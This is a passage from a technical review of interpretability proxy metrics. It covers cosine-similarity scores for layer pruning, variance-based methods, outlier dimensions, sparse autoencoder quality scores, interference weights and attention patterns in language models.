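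The cosine-similarity score fails most clearly on layer 16 of OLMo. The score is very low there, yet removing the layer cut accuracy by an average of 66%, and without it OLMo does no better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues think that OLMo shows the amplification from their proof. That is plausible, but the accuracy figures alone don't establish it, because they would look the same if later layers worked badly on input unlike what they were trained on. Either way, someone who used the score to choose which layers to delete would probably delete this one early.

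Hinostroza and colleagues also compared how each measure ranked the 28 layers. The cosine-similarity score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. A random ranking would be wrong in 27 cases out of 28, or 96.4%, but a good measure could also do badly on this test. If twenty layers each contribute about half a percentage point of accuracy, their true order depends on a few questions, and no measure that takes little compute could be expected to recover it. Their finding that 53.6% of the ranks were substantially wrong is more informative, but judging it requires knowing how often a random ranking makes errors of the same size.

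This objection applies less to the correlations, since near-ties have little effect on them. But the cosine-similarity scores barely change from one dataset to another, so the 280 points for each model are closer to 28 layers measured ten times than to 280 separate tests. In OLMo, layers 8 and 16 matter far more than the others, so the correlation must depend heavily on the scores of those two. Underrating a critical layer is still a serious fault in the score, because for most purposes it is worse than putting twenty dispensable layers in the wrong order.

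### Whether the same layers matter for every task

The cosine-similarity score would be more useful if a layer's importance were fixed, because one quick measurement would then serve every use of the model. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, measured the score on four datasets: web text (C4), instructions (LIMA), programming problems (CodeAlpaca) and mathematics (MathInstruct). The four rows of their heat map look much alike, and the scores are lowest in the deeper layers, except for the last few. Hinostroza and colleagues read this as a claim that a layer's relevance is largely independent of the task, and redrew the map using accuracy instead.

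The effect of removing a layer varies a great deal between tasks. Removing layer 14 of OLMo worsens results by about 41% on MathInstruct and about 1% on CodeAlpaca. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improves results on MathInstruct by about 25% but worsens them on CodeAlpaca by about 6%. After putting the two measures on a common scale, Hinostroza and colleagues found that a typical layer's relevance varied much more across datasets than its cosine-similarity score did, in all three models.

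Greater variation doesn't by itself show that a measure is better, because random error would also make relevance vary. On C4, LIMA, CodeAlpaca and MathInstruct, "accuracy" means whether the model correctly predicts the last token of each text, which is a narrow measure. But differences such as 41% against 1% are hard to attribute to chance. In a separate check on Llama 3 8B, the pattern of relevance was largely stable from about 500 examples to 3,000.

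Related tasks seem to share their important layers. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that when layers were zeroed one at a time, accuracy on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH500, fell sharply at the same layers. These were layer 23 in a Qwen model and layers 15 and 18 in a Llama model, and further training after pre-training didn't change them. Hinostroza and colleagues found some sharing across less similar tasks too. When they used an easy science test to decide which quarter of Llama 3 8B to delete, the smaller model also did well on most other benchmarks. The exceptions were BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. No other benchmark was a good guide to which layers to delete for these two.

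He et al.'s main result doesn't depend on how one reads the heat map. They scored attention layers (all the heads in a layer) separately from MLPs, deleted those with the lowest scores, and ran benchmarks. Deleting half of Llama-2-70B's 80 attention layers lowered its average accuracy from 73.9 to 71.5. In Llama-2-13B, deleting eight attention layers lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting eight whole layers lowered it by 7.5. These results are direct evidence that the models could do without those attention layers on those tests, but accuracy can drop abruptly when more are deleted. Llama 3 8B's average fell from 67.6 to 65.8 with 12 attention layers deleted, and to 55.4 with 16 deleted.

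A low score for an attention layer may also have little to do with what the model learned. A later paper from the same group, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He et al., 2026), reports that attention layers are already redundant in models with random weights. It attributes this to sparse attention patterns, token vectors that have become too similar, and the small size of what attention layers add to the stream. *Dead Salmons* calls for this kind of comparison between trained and untrained models, and here the two show much the same thing. So a low score is not, by itself, evidence that a layer has no function as a result of training.

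### Whether reasoning needs the deep layers

Gromov and colleagues used a close relative of the score to study what the deeper layers are for. They look for a run of $n$ neighbouring layers that, taken together, turn the stream as little as possible. If $x^{(l)}$ is the vector for the last token of a text as it enters layer $l$, the distance across the run is

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{(l)}\cdot x^{(l+n)}}{\lVert x^{(l)}\rVert\,\lVert x^{(l+n)}\rVert}\right),$$

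averaged over many texts. They delete the run with the smallest distance, usually a deep one, and may then fine-tune the model briefly to repair the join, which they call healing.

Llama-2 models kept most of their accuracy on MMLU until they had lost 45% to 55% of their layers, then dropped suddenly to chance. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral 7B and about 20% for the Qwen models. But losing any layers made Llama-2-70B worse at GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and at HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage.

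Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations. The deep layers might be needed for reasoning, or they might be needed whenever a model has to write many tokens before it answers. To test between these, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU before choosing an option. Its accuracy again held steady at first as layers were removed, which favours the reasoning explanation. They called this "some initial evidence", and it is fairly weak, because the full model scored only about 43% this way, against about 69% when it answered directly.

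Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B. When they used cosine similarity to choose which layers to remove, they saw a similar pattern, in which accuracy held up on MMLU and fell fastest on GSM8K. When they instead chose layers by accuracy on each task's training questions, accuracy on HellaSwag stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers removed, and removing two layers had little effect on GSM8K.

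The two methods in this comparison differ in procedure as well as in measure. Gromov and colleagues' method removes one block of consecutive layers, whereas Hinostroza and colleagues removed one layer at a time from anywhere in the model and remeasured the remaining layers after each removal. When Hinostroza and colleagues tried cosine similarity with their own procedure, the decline on HellaSwag became less abrupt, so the procedure accounts for part of the improvement. They say their main conclusion still holds.

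The claim that a task needs all of a model's layers fails for HellaSwag. One set of layers that the model can lose is enough to refute it, however the set was found. Damage from deleting a set chosen by cosine similarity wouldn't prove the claim, because a better choice might still exist. The narrower claim that deep layers matter for reasoning remains open, since the layers chosen by accuracy needn't be deep, and the model could still lose only a couple of layers without hurting its accuracy on GSM8K.

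In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that doesn't involve cosine similarity. They removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. On HellaSwag, only the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B mattered much. On GSM8K, removing certain middle or deep layers caused sharp drops in both models, and the largest in Qwen3-8B exceeded 50 percentage points. The critical layers in Qwen3-8B included the last one, which Gromov and colleagues had already advised never to delete, but also earlier ones such as layer 23. So the claim about deep layers holds up reasonably well for multi-step arithmetic, but grouping HellaSwag with it was probably a mistake.

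### Choosing layers to delete

If someone just wants a smaller model and will test the result anyway, the score only has to identify layers that can be removed with an acceptable loss in performance.

Cosine similarity is a much faster way than accuracy to choose which parts of a model to delete. To choose a quarter of Llama 3 8B, Hinostroza and colleagues needed an average of 8.6 minutes with cosine similarity and 4.6 hours with accuracy on the same graphics processor. They estimate that choosing half of a 70-billion-parameter model by accuracy would take between 1 and 8.5 days on two faster processors, depending on the calibration data.

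The table, taken from Hinostroza and colleagues' results, gives Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on eight benchmarks after 25% is removed. The full model averages 70.0.

| How the layers were chosen and the model treated | By accuracy | By cosine similarity | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each task, no fine-tuning | 67.5 | 59.5 | 37.5 |
| Separately for each task, then fine-tuned on it | 73.2 | 72.6 | 62.7 |
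| Once for all tasks, using a mixture of their training data | 65.0 | 60.1 | |
| Once for all tasks, using C4 | 50.2 | 59.7 | |

The first row supports Hinostroza and colleagues. Choosing by accuracy gains eight points when an engineer knows what the model is for and can't fine-tune it. In the same row, cosine similarity recovers nearly three quarters of the gap between a random choice and a choice by accuracy, even though 93.8% of its ranks are wrong. Some of its lead over a random choice may come from sparing the first and last layers, which almost any measure would do but a random choice might not.

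After fine-tuning, pruning by accuracy has almost no advantage over pruning by cosine similarity when 25% of the layers are removed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the two methods score 60.5 and 59.6. With half of the layers removed, they score 42.2 and 31.2, and on MMLU the model pruned by accuracy gets 55.5%, while the one pruned by cosine similarity gets 26.1%, barely above chance. With three quarters removed, neither method works well. The near-tie at 25% matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune, but it isn't evidence that the two methods chose equally unimportant layers, because fine-tuning changes the remaining weights, which can then compensate for the deleted layers.

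In the last row, accuracy does more than nine points worse than cosine similarity. The C4 measurement uses predictions of the last token of 1,500 web texts, and the layers that matter least for that are evidently not the ones that matter least for answering questions. Cosine similarity gives an average of about 60 whichever calibration data it uses. This insensitivity to the task makes it a poor tool for explaining how a model does a particular task, but helps an engineer who doesn't know how people will use the model.

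The most favourable evidence for cosine similarity comes from Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*. Their method replaces a run of layers with a single matrix, fitted to keep the stream after that point as close as possible to what it would have been. To find the best way to choose the run, they tried every run of eight neighbouring layers in Llama 3 8B. Replacing the runs with the smallest cosine distance from start to end gave the most accurate models, while replacing those with the smallest straight-line distance tended to give the worst.

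This result seems to contradict the weak correlations in Pythia, Mistral and OLMo because the two experiments tested different things. Each run of eight layers shares seven with the next, so both the distance and the accuracy change gradually as the run moves through the model, and the score only needs to indicate the right region. Hinostroza and colleagues tested whether the score could distinguish individual layers within a region. Shopkhoev and colleagues also checked only one model, and their overlapping runs provide fewer independent comparisons than the number of runs suggests.

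Their results also show that layers with a small cosine distance still affect the model's predictions. When they cut a quarter of Llama 3 8B by Gromov and colleagues' method, average accuracy on benchmarks fell from 0.70 to 0.58, but perplexity rose from about 3 to about 2,217. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always chose evenly among three tokens would have a perplexity of 3.) Replacing the missing layers with a fitted matrix brought perplexity down to about 21 and accuracy up to 0.62. The deleted layers had been making a fairly simple change, small in angle, that the rest of the model relied on.

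How well the score works also depends on the model. *SimDiff* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ShortGPT, which deletes the layers with the lowest cosine-similarity scores, on three models. The perplexity of LLaMA2-7B rose fairly steadily as layers were deleted, while Mistral-7B-v0.3 and LLaMA3.1-8B held up at first and then collapsed. Chen and colleagues suspect this is partly because the score ignores the length of the vector a layer adds. When they combined the score with a measure of that length, LLaMA2-7B retained 91.4% of its performance after a 25% cut, compared with 88.5% with ShortGPT.

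If the pruned model can be fine-tuned, a measure may not be needed to choose which layers to delete. Gromov and colleagues deleted the deepest layers except the last, without measuring anything. The resulting models were poor, but after fine-tuning they nearly matched those from the distance-based method. In *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) deleted the final layers of several Llama models, then fine-tuned the last three remaining layers and the unembedding. This beat the best existing pruning methods, by 5.6% to 17.3% on one of the models.

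### Redundant for what purpose

Accuracy-based relevance measures what Hinostroza and colleagues care about more directly than an angle does, but a layer's relevance still depends on how the model's answers are scored. Song and colleagues removed the same layers, asked the same MMLU questions, and scored the answers in different ways. Only the first few layers seemed to matter when they compared the probabilities the model gave to the options, but removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops when the model had to write its answer. An engineer who looked only at the first kind of score could conclude that most layers were unnecessary, remove them, and then find that the model no longer wrote coherent answers.

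Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models*, studied the same problem for sets of layers. They used seven search algorithms to choose seven or nine layers to delete from each of three eight-billion-parameter models. The algorithms chose layers either to keep perplexity low on C4 or to preserve the margin by which the model scored right answers above wrong ones on commonsense questions.

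The goal strongly affected which layers the algorithms deleted. When protecting perplexity in Llama 3 8B, they mostly deleted two compact groups of layers, 9 to 12 and 22 to 26. When protecting the margin, they deleted layers scattered through the model and agreed less on which ones to delete. Among the models pruned for perplexity, those with the best perplexity did not have the best accuracy on reasoning questions. The rank correlation between the two was negative in five of six conditions and reached −0.78.

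Kim and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on the objective as well as on the model. Their experiment doesn't quite isolate the objective, because the calibration text also changed, from web pages to commonsense questions. Each rank correlation is also based on only seven pruned models, some of them nearly identical. Song and colleagues' comparison isolates the objective better, because it changes only how the same questions are scored, and it supports the same conclusion.

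Even with the objective settled, a ranking of single layers may not identify a good set to delete. Kim and colleagues point out that the harm from removing two groups of layers together generally differs from the sum of the harms from removing each alone, because every removal changes what the later layers receive. When Hinostroza and colleagues deleted a quarter of Mistral's layers using MathInstruct, layer 17 went from moderately important in the full model to highly important once some of the later layers were gone. Deleting the eight layers that first looked least relevant left an accuracy of 0.22. Deleting one layer at a time, and remeasuring the rest after each deletion, removed a different eight and left an accuracy of 0.44.

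## Do large activations, variances and weights mark what matters?

Many ways of studying activations give the largest signals the most weight, whereas the cosine-similarity score for layers ignores the size of a vector. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Researchers often plot the first two of these components, or keep the first few and discard the rest. Cosine similarity between the activations for two inputs also depends mostly on large signals, because it is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations with as little squared error as possible, and reconstructing a signal that varies a lot reduces that error more than reconstructing one that varies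 a little.

Suppose a component stores two yes-or-no facts about a text. It stores the first as a number $a$, which is 3 or −3, and the second as a number $b$, which is 0.3 or −0.3. All four combinations are equally common. A later component reads them by computing

$$\text{score} = a + 10b.$$

Each fact moves the score up or down by 3, so they matter equally. But the variance of $a$ is 9 and the variance of $b$ is 0.09, so the first fact accounts for 99% of the variance in the activations. Keeping only the top principal component preserves that 99% but loses half of what the later component computes. The score is then always 3 or −3, when it should be 6, 0 or −6. The cosine between the activations (3, 0.3) and (3, −0.3) is 0.98, although they lead to scores of 6 and 0. An SAE that missed the second fact could still explain 99% of the variance.

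In a real network, too, multiplying an activation by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten leaves the output unchanged, apart from any effect on normalisation. An activation's size therefore can't show how much it matters unless we also know how later components use it. Size might still be a useful guide if training tended to give important signals large activations, but only experiments can show whether training does this.

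### Easy and hard features

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to compute several features at once, each with its own output, so that no feature mattered more to the task than another. In the simplest experiment, a small network made only of MLP layers received a list of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to copy a particular number from the list (the easy feature), and the other had to report whether the sum of four other numbers was odd (the hard feature). After training, the network did both perfectly on lists it had not seen before.

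They then measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented each feature. If $\phi$ is the layer's activation vector for an input, with the average over all inputs subtracted, and $\hat\phi_f$ is the best linear prediction of that vector from the value of feature $f$ alone, the share of variance that the feature explains is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi - \hat\phi_f \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi \rVert^2}.$$

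*Representation biases*, a follow-up paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. A plot of the first two principal components shows one cluster for each value of the easy feature and no clear trace of the hard one. Someone who saw only this plot might miss that the network also computed the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept just those two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

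Explained variance is only correlational evidence, so they also intervened on one of the trained networks. For each feature, they subtracted the activations predicted when it was absent from those predicted when it was present, and added or subtracted multiples of this difference. Moving along the easy feature's direction flipped the network's answer about that feature on every input and did not change its answers about the hard feature. Moving along the hard feature's direction did the opposite, except when the change was extremely large. Flipping the answer about the hard feature also took a much smaller change. The network was evidently more sensitive to the weaker signal, as with the weight of 10 in the example above.

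The difference in variance arose partly because networks learn easy features first. It narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one. Another cause was that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads the associated variance over more patterns of activation. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted all the variance associated with its four inputs, the difference vanished. A feature present in 10% of the training data also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, even though the network had mastered both.

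Variance therefore depends partly on how training went, and the bias is too irregular to correct with a simple rule. Transformers usually represented simple features more strongly just before the output, but in a task about nested brackets, the depth of nesting accounted for the most variance in an earlier part of the model. One type of image classifier represented shape more strongly than colour, although shape took longest to learn. With a certain combination of training methods, even the small MLP networks represented hard features slightly more strongly.

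These experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, and the features were equally important by design. Importance and variance may go together more often in models trained on ordinary data. Lampinen and colleagues mention concurrent work on image classifiers in which simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions. A signal can also become important because it is strong. When they trained new classifiers on their own networks' activations, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature if the easy and hard features were equally and highly predictive of the answer. A later layer might develop the same preference during training. These are reasons to look at high-variance signals first, but not to discard the others untested.

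### Dimensions with extreme values

A language model's activation vectors have 768 or more dimensions, and some dimensions consistently have far larger values than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called these "rogue dimensions". The cosine between two vectors is a sum with one term per dimension, and they measured how much each rogue dimension contributes to it.

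In the later layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, between one and five dimensions dominated the average similarity between randomly chosen tokens. XLNet was the most extreme case, with a single dimension supplying at least 99% of that average in two layers. In its last layer, the top dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

Timkey and van Schijndel then set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated the cosine made almost no difference. The mismatch was milder in BERT, and rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, though nowhere near in proportion to their share of the cosine. The test may understate their role because it zeroed each dimension after normalisation, when a rogue dimension could already have influenced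 the number by which the model divided all the others.

Cosine similarity had already misled researchers about the last layers. They had compared the cosines between word vectors with human judgments of how similar the words are. The two matched poorly in the last layers, which suggested that those layers no longer represented word meanings well. Timkey and van Schijndel put all dimensions on the same scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The last layers then matched human judgments about as well as the middle ones, or better.

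Later work found a function for some of these large values. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight larger models. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its typical activation was among the most extreme 1% of all activations in the layer. They gave each model 50,000 passages from Wikipedia and checked how often it predicted the next token correctly with and without its outlier dimensions.

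| Model | Outlier dimensions | Their average size, in standard deviations above the mean | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with outliers set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 9.8 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 9.6 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| llama-8b | 12 | 11.9 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 10.8 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 8.8 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| stable-12b | 23 | 9.2 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
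| gemma-9b | 6 | 17.2 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| opt-13b | 4 | 29.1 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Setting the same number of random dimensions to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. This control is weaker than it looks, because zeroing a very large value disturbs a model more than zeroing a small one, regardless of what the model uses each value for.

The pattern of errors is better evidence that the outliers have a function. In the first five models in the table, they favour common words. Without them, pythia-12b predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. With only its 36 outliers, it predicted 195, and chose "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Predicting common words is a sensible default when nothing else is known, and the other dimensions can outweigh it when the context makes a rarer word more likely. The finding may not extend to all kinds of models, since earlier work on BERT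 reported the opposite, that removing extreme dimensions made it predict more frequent words.

The two models with the most extreme outliers lost the least accuracy. They also had the fewest outliers, but Macocco and colleagues found another reason when they added up the outliers' direct contributions to the logits of the favoured words. In pythia-12b, 36 outliers contributed about as much as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. In opt-13b, the contributions cancelled out, so their total was close to zero. An extreme activation is thus a good reason to test a dimension, but the resulting loss can range from negligible to severe.

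### Estimates of intrinsic dimension

Researchers also use distances between activations to estimate a layer's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the set of activations. For example, a curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even if it winds through a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many studies have found that the estimates rise over a network's early layers and fall later, and some have interpreted the rise as a phase in which the network forms abstractions.

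Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next in almost any standard network. Such a network can stretch the distance between two inputs only by a limited factor, so it can bend a curve or collapse it to a point, but it can't turn the curve into a surface. The rising estimates must therefore reflect something other than the true intrinsic dimension.

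The usual estimators compare the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours. In the simplest version, if $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours, the estimate at that point is

$$\hat d = \frac{1}{\ln(T_2/T_1)}.$$

The estimate is based on the idea that in a space of many dimensions, a point has many neighbours at almost the same distance. With distances of 1 and 1.1, the estimate is about 10.5. Adding 1 to both distances, making them 2 and 2.1, nearly doubles it to 20.5.

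Schulte and Rügamer found this kind of growth in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, the activations for different texts moved apart, and distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. The estimates also rose and fell with a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over different directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates pick up this spread, based on the resemblance between the two curves. They didn't change the spread to see whether the estimates followed.

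The theorem concerns dimension at arbitrarily small distances, so a researcher could still defend these estimates as measures of a coarser property. A network could crumple a curve so tightly that it filled a surface at any distance a finite sample can resolve, and later layers may depend on this coarser property. The strict definition doesn't help with language models. They receive sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so their activations form a set of separate points, and Schulte and Rügamer show that the strict dimension is therefore zero in every layer. But a researcher who makes this defence can no longer claim to have measured the intrinsic dimension, and has still not proven the link with abstraction.

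### Quality scores for sparse autoencoders

Developers of SAEs face a similar problem, because they need a way to tell whether a new design is better than an old one. The standard reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained. If $\hat x$ is the SAE's reconstruction of an activation $x$,

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\text{Var}(x)}.$$

A good SAE should explain most of the variance with few active features. The standard sparsity score is the average number of features active at once. Sparsity and explained variance are among the core measures in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests, but *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), which uses SAEBench, calls them insufficient for evaluating SAEs.

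One reason is that omitting low-variance features adds little squared error, as Lampinen and colleagues point out. Another comes from an experiment described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies. SAEs were trained on the activations of networks with random weights, and in several settings they got similar overall scores to SAEs trained on the activations of trained networks. The scores therefore don't show that an SAE has found something the network learned, which is the failure *Dead Salmons* warns about.

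Better reconstruction doesn't reliably mean better features either. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail, reconstructed activations slightly less well than other recent designs but did far better on tests of whether an SAE keeps different concepts in separate features.

These scores are hard to judge because no one knows which features a language model really uses. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) argues that researchers have to check the scores before they trust the designs that score best, and proposes doing so with artificial activations built from about 16,000 known features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a smaller experiment with 128 known features and an SAE that keeps a fixed number of features active for each input. The SAE recovered 98.4% of the known features when it kept 20 active, but only 23.4%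 when it kept 50. Allowing more active features should make the input easier to reconstruct, so a developer who relied on reconstruction might choose the setting that recovers fewer features. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend reporting separately how well an SAE reconstructs its input, recovers known features and preserves the model's behaviour.

### When direction is a better guide than size

A measurement is more likely to reflect function if it resembles the input that the model's components receive. In most Transformers, the normalisation before each component removes most of the information about the stream vector's length, but a standard SAE takes the vector before this step. It scores each feature by the inner product of the activation and the feature's direction, which is the cosine of the angle between them multiplied by their lengths. A long activation therefore raises the scores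 of many features, whatever it represents.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, let training decide how much the length should count. Their SAEs score feature $i$ as

$$s_i(x) = c\,\lVert x\rVert^{\alpha}\cos(x, w_i) + \beta_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's direction and $c$, $\alpha$ and $\beta_i$ are learned. An $\alpha$ of 1 gives the inner product, and an $\alpha$ of 0 gives the cosine alone. In layer 18 of the open model Qwen3-8B, $\alpha$ settled at about 0.26. When each feature had its own $\alpha$, none went above 0.5, although all of them had started at 0.

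The new and standard SAEs both explained about 77% of the variance, and a language model judged similar proportions of their features to be interpretable. But the single feature that best identified a labelled concept, such as a language or a news topic, was on average 81.3% accurate in the new SAE and 66.7% accurate in the standard one. Most of the standard SAE's features had no counterpart in the new one. 86% of these unmatched features' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors, so they seem to have been responding largely to vector length.

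The SAEs also behaved differently in a causal test. Naihin and Stambler removed the features that best predicted a concept, then compared the intended effect on the model's output with the side effects. As they removed more features, the ratio of intended effect to side effects rose from 8.4 to 21.8 for the new SAE and fell from 5.6 to 1.4 for the standard one. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the variance explained. Length isn't always a distraction, though, since standard SAEs were 3.5 percentage points better at detecting sentiment.

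Naihin and Stambler also tested whether direction predicts the effects of ablation. They took a feature's direction from a standard SAE, removed the part of an activation that lay along it, and measured the change in the model's predictions. They checked whether the cosine or the inner product correlated more strongly with this change over many tokens. The cosine had the stronger correlation for about 44% of features at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. The test is somewhat biased against the cosine, because the size of the part removed is exactly the inner product.

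This is good evidence for using the cosine in that model's deeper layers, but the advantage is narrower than the last figure suggests. Among tokens whose vectors had similar lengths, the cosine did better for only 40% to 70% of features. In the deep layers of Pythia and Falcon models, which use a different form of normalisation, the cosine did about as well as chance. The test also compares direction with a mixture of direction and length, so it doesn't show how well length would do alone.

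A separate experiment varied the length and direction of a token's activation independently. At layer 9, randomising the direction changed the model's predictions 2.2 times as much as multiplying the length by between 0.5 and 5. At layer 27, it changed them 11.6 times as much. A larger effect is expected, because a random direction destroys everything the activation represents. The increase with depth is more informative, and it fits the idea that deeper components depend less on length. The size of what a component adds to the stream can still matter, because normalisation divides every part of the stream by the same number, so a large addition still changes the stream's direction more than a small one.

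### Large weights that the model doesn't use

Researchers can try to read a model's mechanism from its weights, without using activations. If one token adds the vector $e$ to the residual stream, and the unembedding computes another token's logit by taking the dot product with the vector $u$, the direct connection between the two tokens has strength $e \cdot u$. Researchers call this a virtual weight because the model stores the two vectors but not their product. A large virtual weight looks like something the model has learned, such as that one token often follows another.

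A large weight may only be a side effect of limited space. A model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions can't keep all its token vectors at right angles, so many pairs overlap even when the tokens are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the resulting connections interference weights, and consider them a central obstacle to describing how a model works in general rather than on a single prompt.

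Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a one-layer Transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", which ends in the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. It does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it.

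To see how common this is, the researchers scored virtual weights in two more ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions on real text. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction error when they ablate the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. They found helpful and harmful weights at every size. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size put "E" second, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

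In some cases, large weights did mark what mattered. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promoted the beginnings of Chinese characters and suppressed pieces of European words, and ablation confirmed that many of these weights were helpful. For another feature, which is active at line breaks in computer code, the largest positive weights came from positions in the text and misleadingly suggested that the feature keeps track of position. Position also reached the feature through the attention heads, and the two contributions nearly cancelled, leaving a roughly constant amount. Negative weights, which kept the feature from responding to other kinds of blank space, mattered more.

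Effectiveness was a much better guide than size to which virtual weights the model could do without. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's prediction error by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the same proportions by size raised it far more. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range.

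Effectiveness is also a proxy, since researchers can estimate it without removing anything. It does better than size because it accounts for when a connection is active and whether the rest of the model outweighs its effect. But the model was still hard to interpret. Nearly half of a random sample of virtual weights were at least slightly helpful, which would leave tens of millions to interpret in a model with only one layer. Estimating effectiveness also took about 537 million tokens of text, and Turner and colleagues do not expect the method to scale well to the largest models.

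## Does an attention pattern show what a head does?

Attention patterns are probably the easiest proxy metric to read, but they show only where a head reads from. The head's function also depends on what it writes to the residual stream and which later components use that output. For example, if a head puts most of its weight on a name whenever the model is about to write that name, the pattern alone doesn't show that the head copies names.

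### What the weights leave out

For each position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$ and compares it with a key vector $k_j$ from every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The attention weight on position $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in these vectors. The weights for each position $i$ add up to 1. The head then adds

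$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

to the stream, where $v_j$ is the vector it would write if all its weight were on position $j$. An attention pattern displays the weights $a_{ij}$ and leaves out the vectors $v_j$.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the opening token and 0.1 to "Mary". If $v_j$ has a length of 0.1 for the opening token and 5 for "Mary", their contributions have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5. "Mary" gets a ninth of the opening token's weight but contributes more than five times as much.

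A large contribution still has no effect unless a later component or the unembedding responds to its direction. The effect can also be the opposite of what the pattern suggests. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that attends to an earlier appearance of a word the model is about to predict and lowers that word's logit. Someone looking only at its attention pattern could easily mistake it for a head that copies. By the middle of a model, the stream vector at the position of "Mary" also holds information that earlier heads brought there from other words, so a head can attend to that position without using the name.

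In 2019, researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly using recurrent networks that classify text rather than Transformers. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out, and that very different weights could often give almost the same prediction. Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, zeroed attention weights and found that their size was an unreliable guide to which parts of the input a decision depended on. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had picked alternative weights separately for each text, which doesn't show that a trained model would produce them. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one plausible explanation. The dispute was partly about what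 should count as an explanation. For induction heads, researchers have been able to test the more specific claim that a particular attention pattern identifies heads that do a particular job.

### Induction heads and their score

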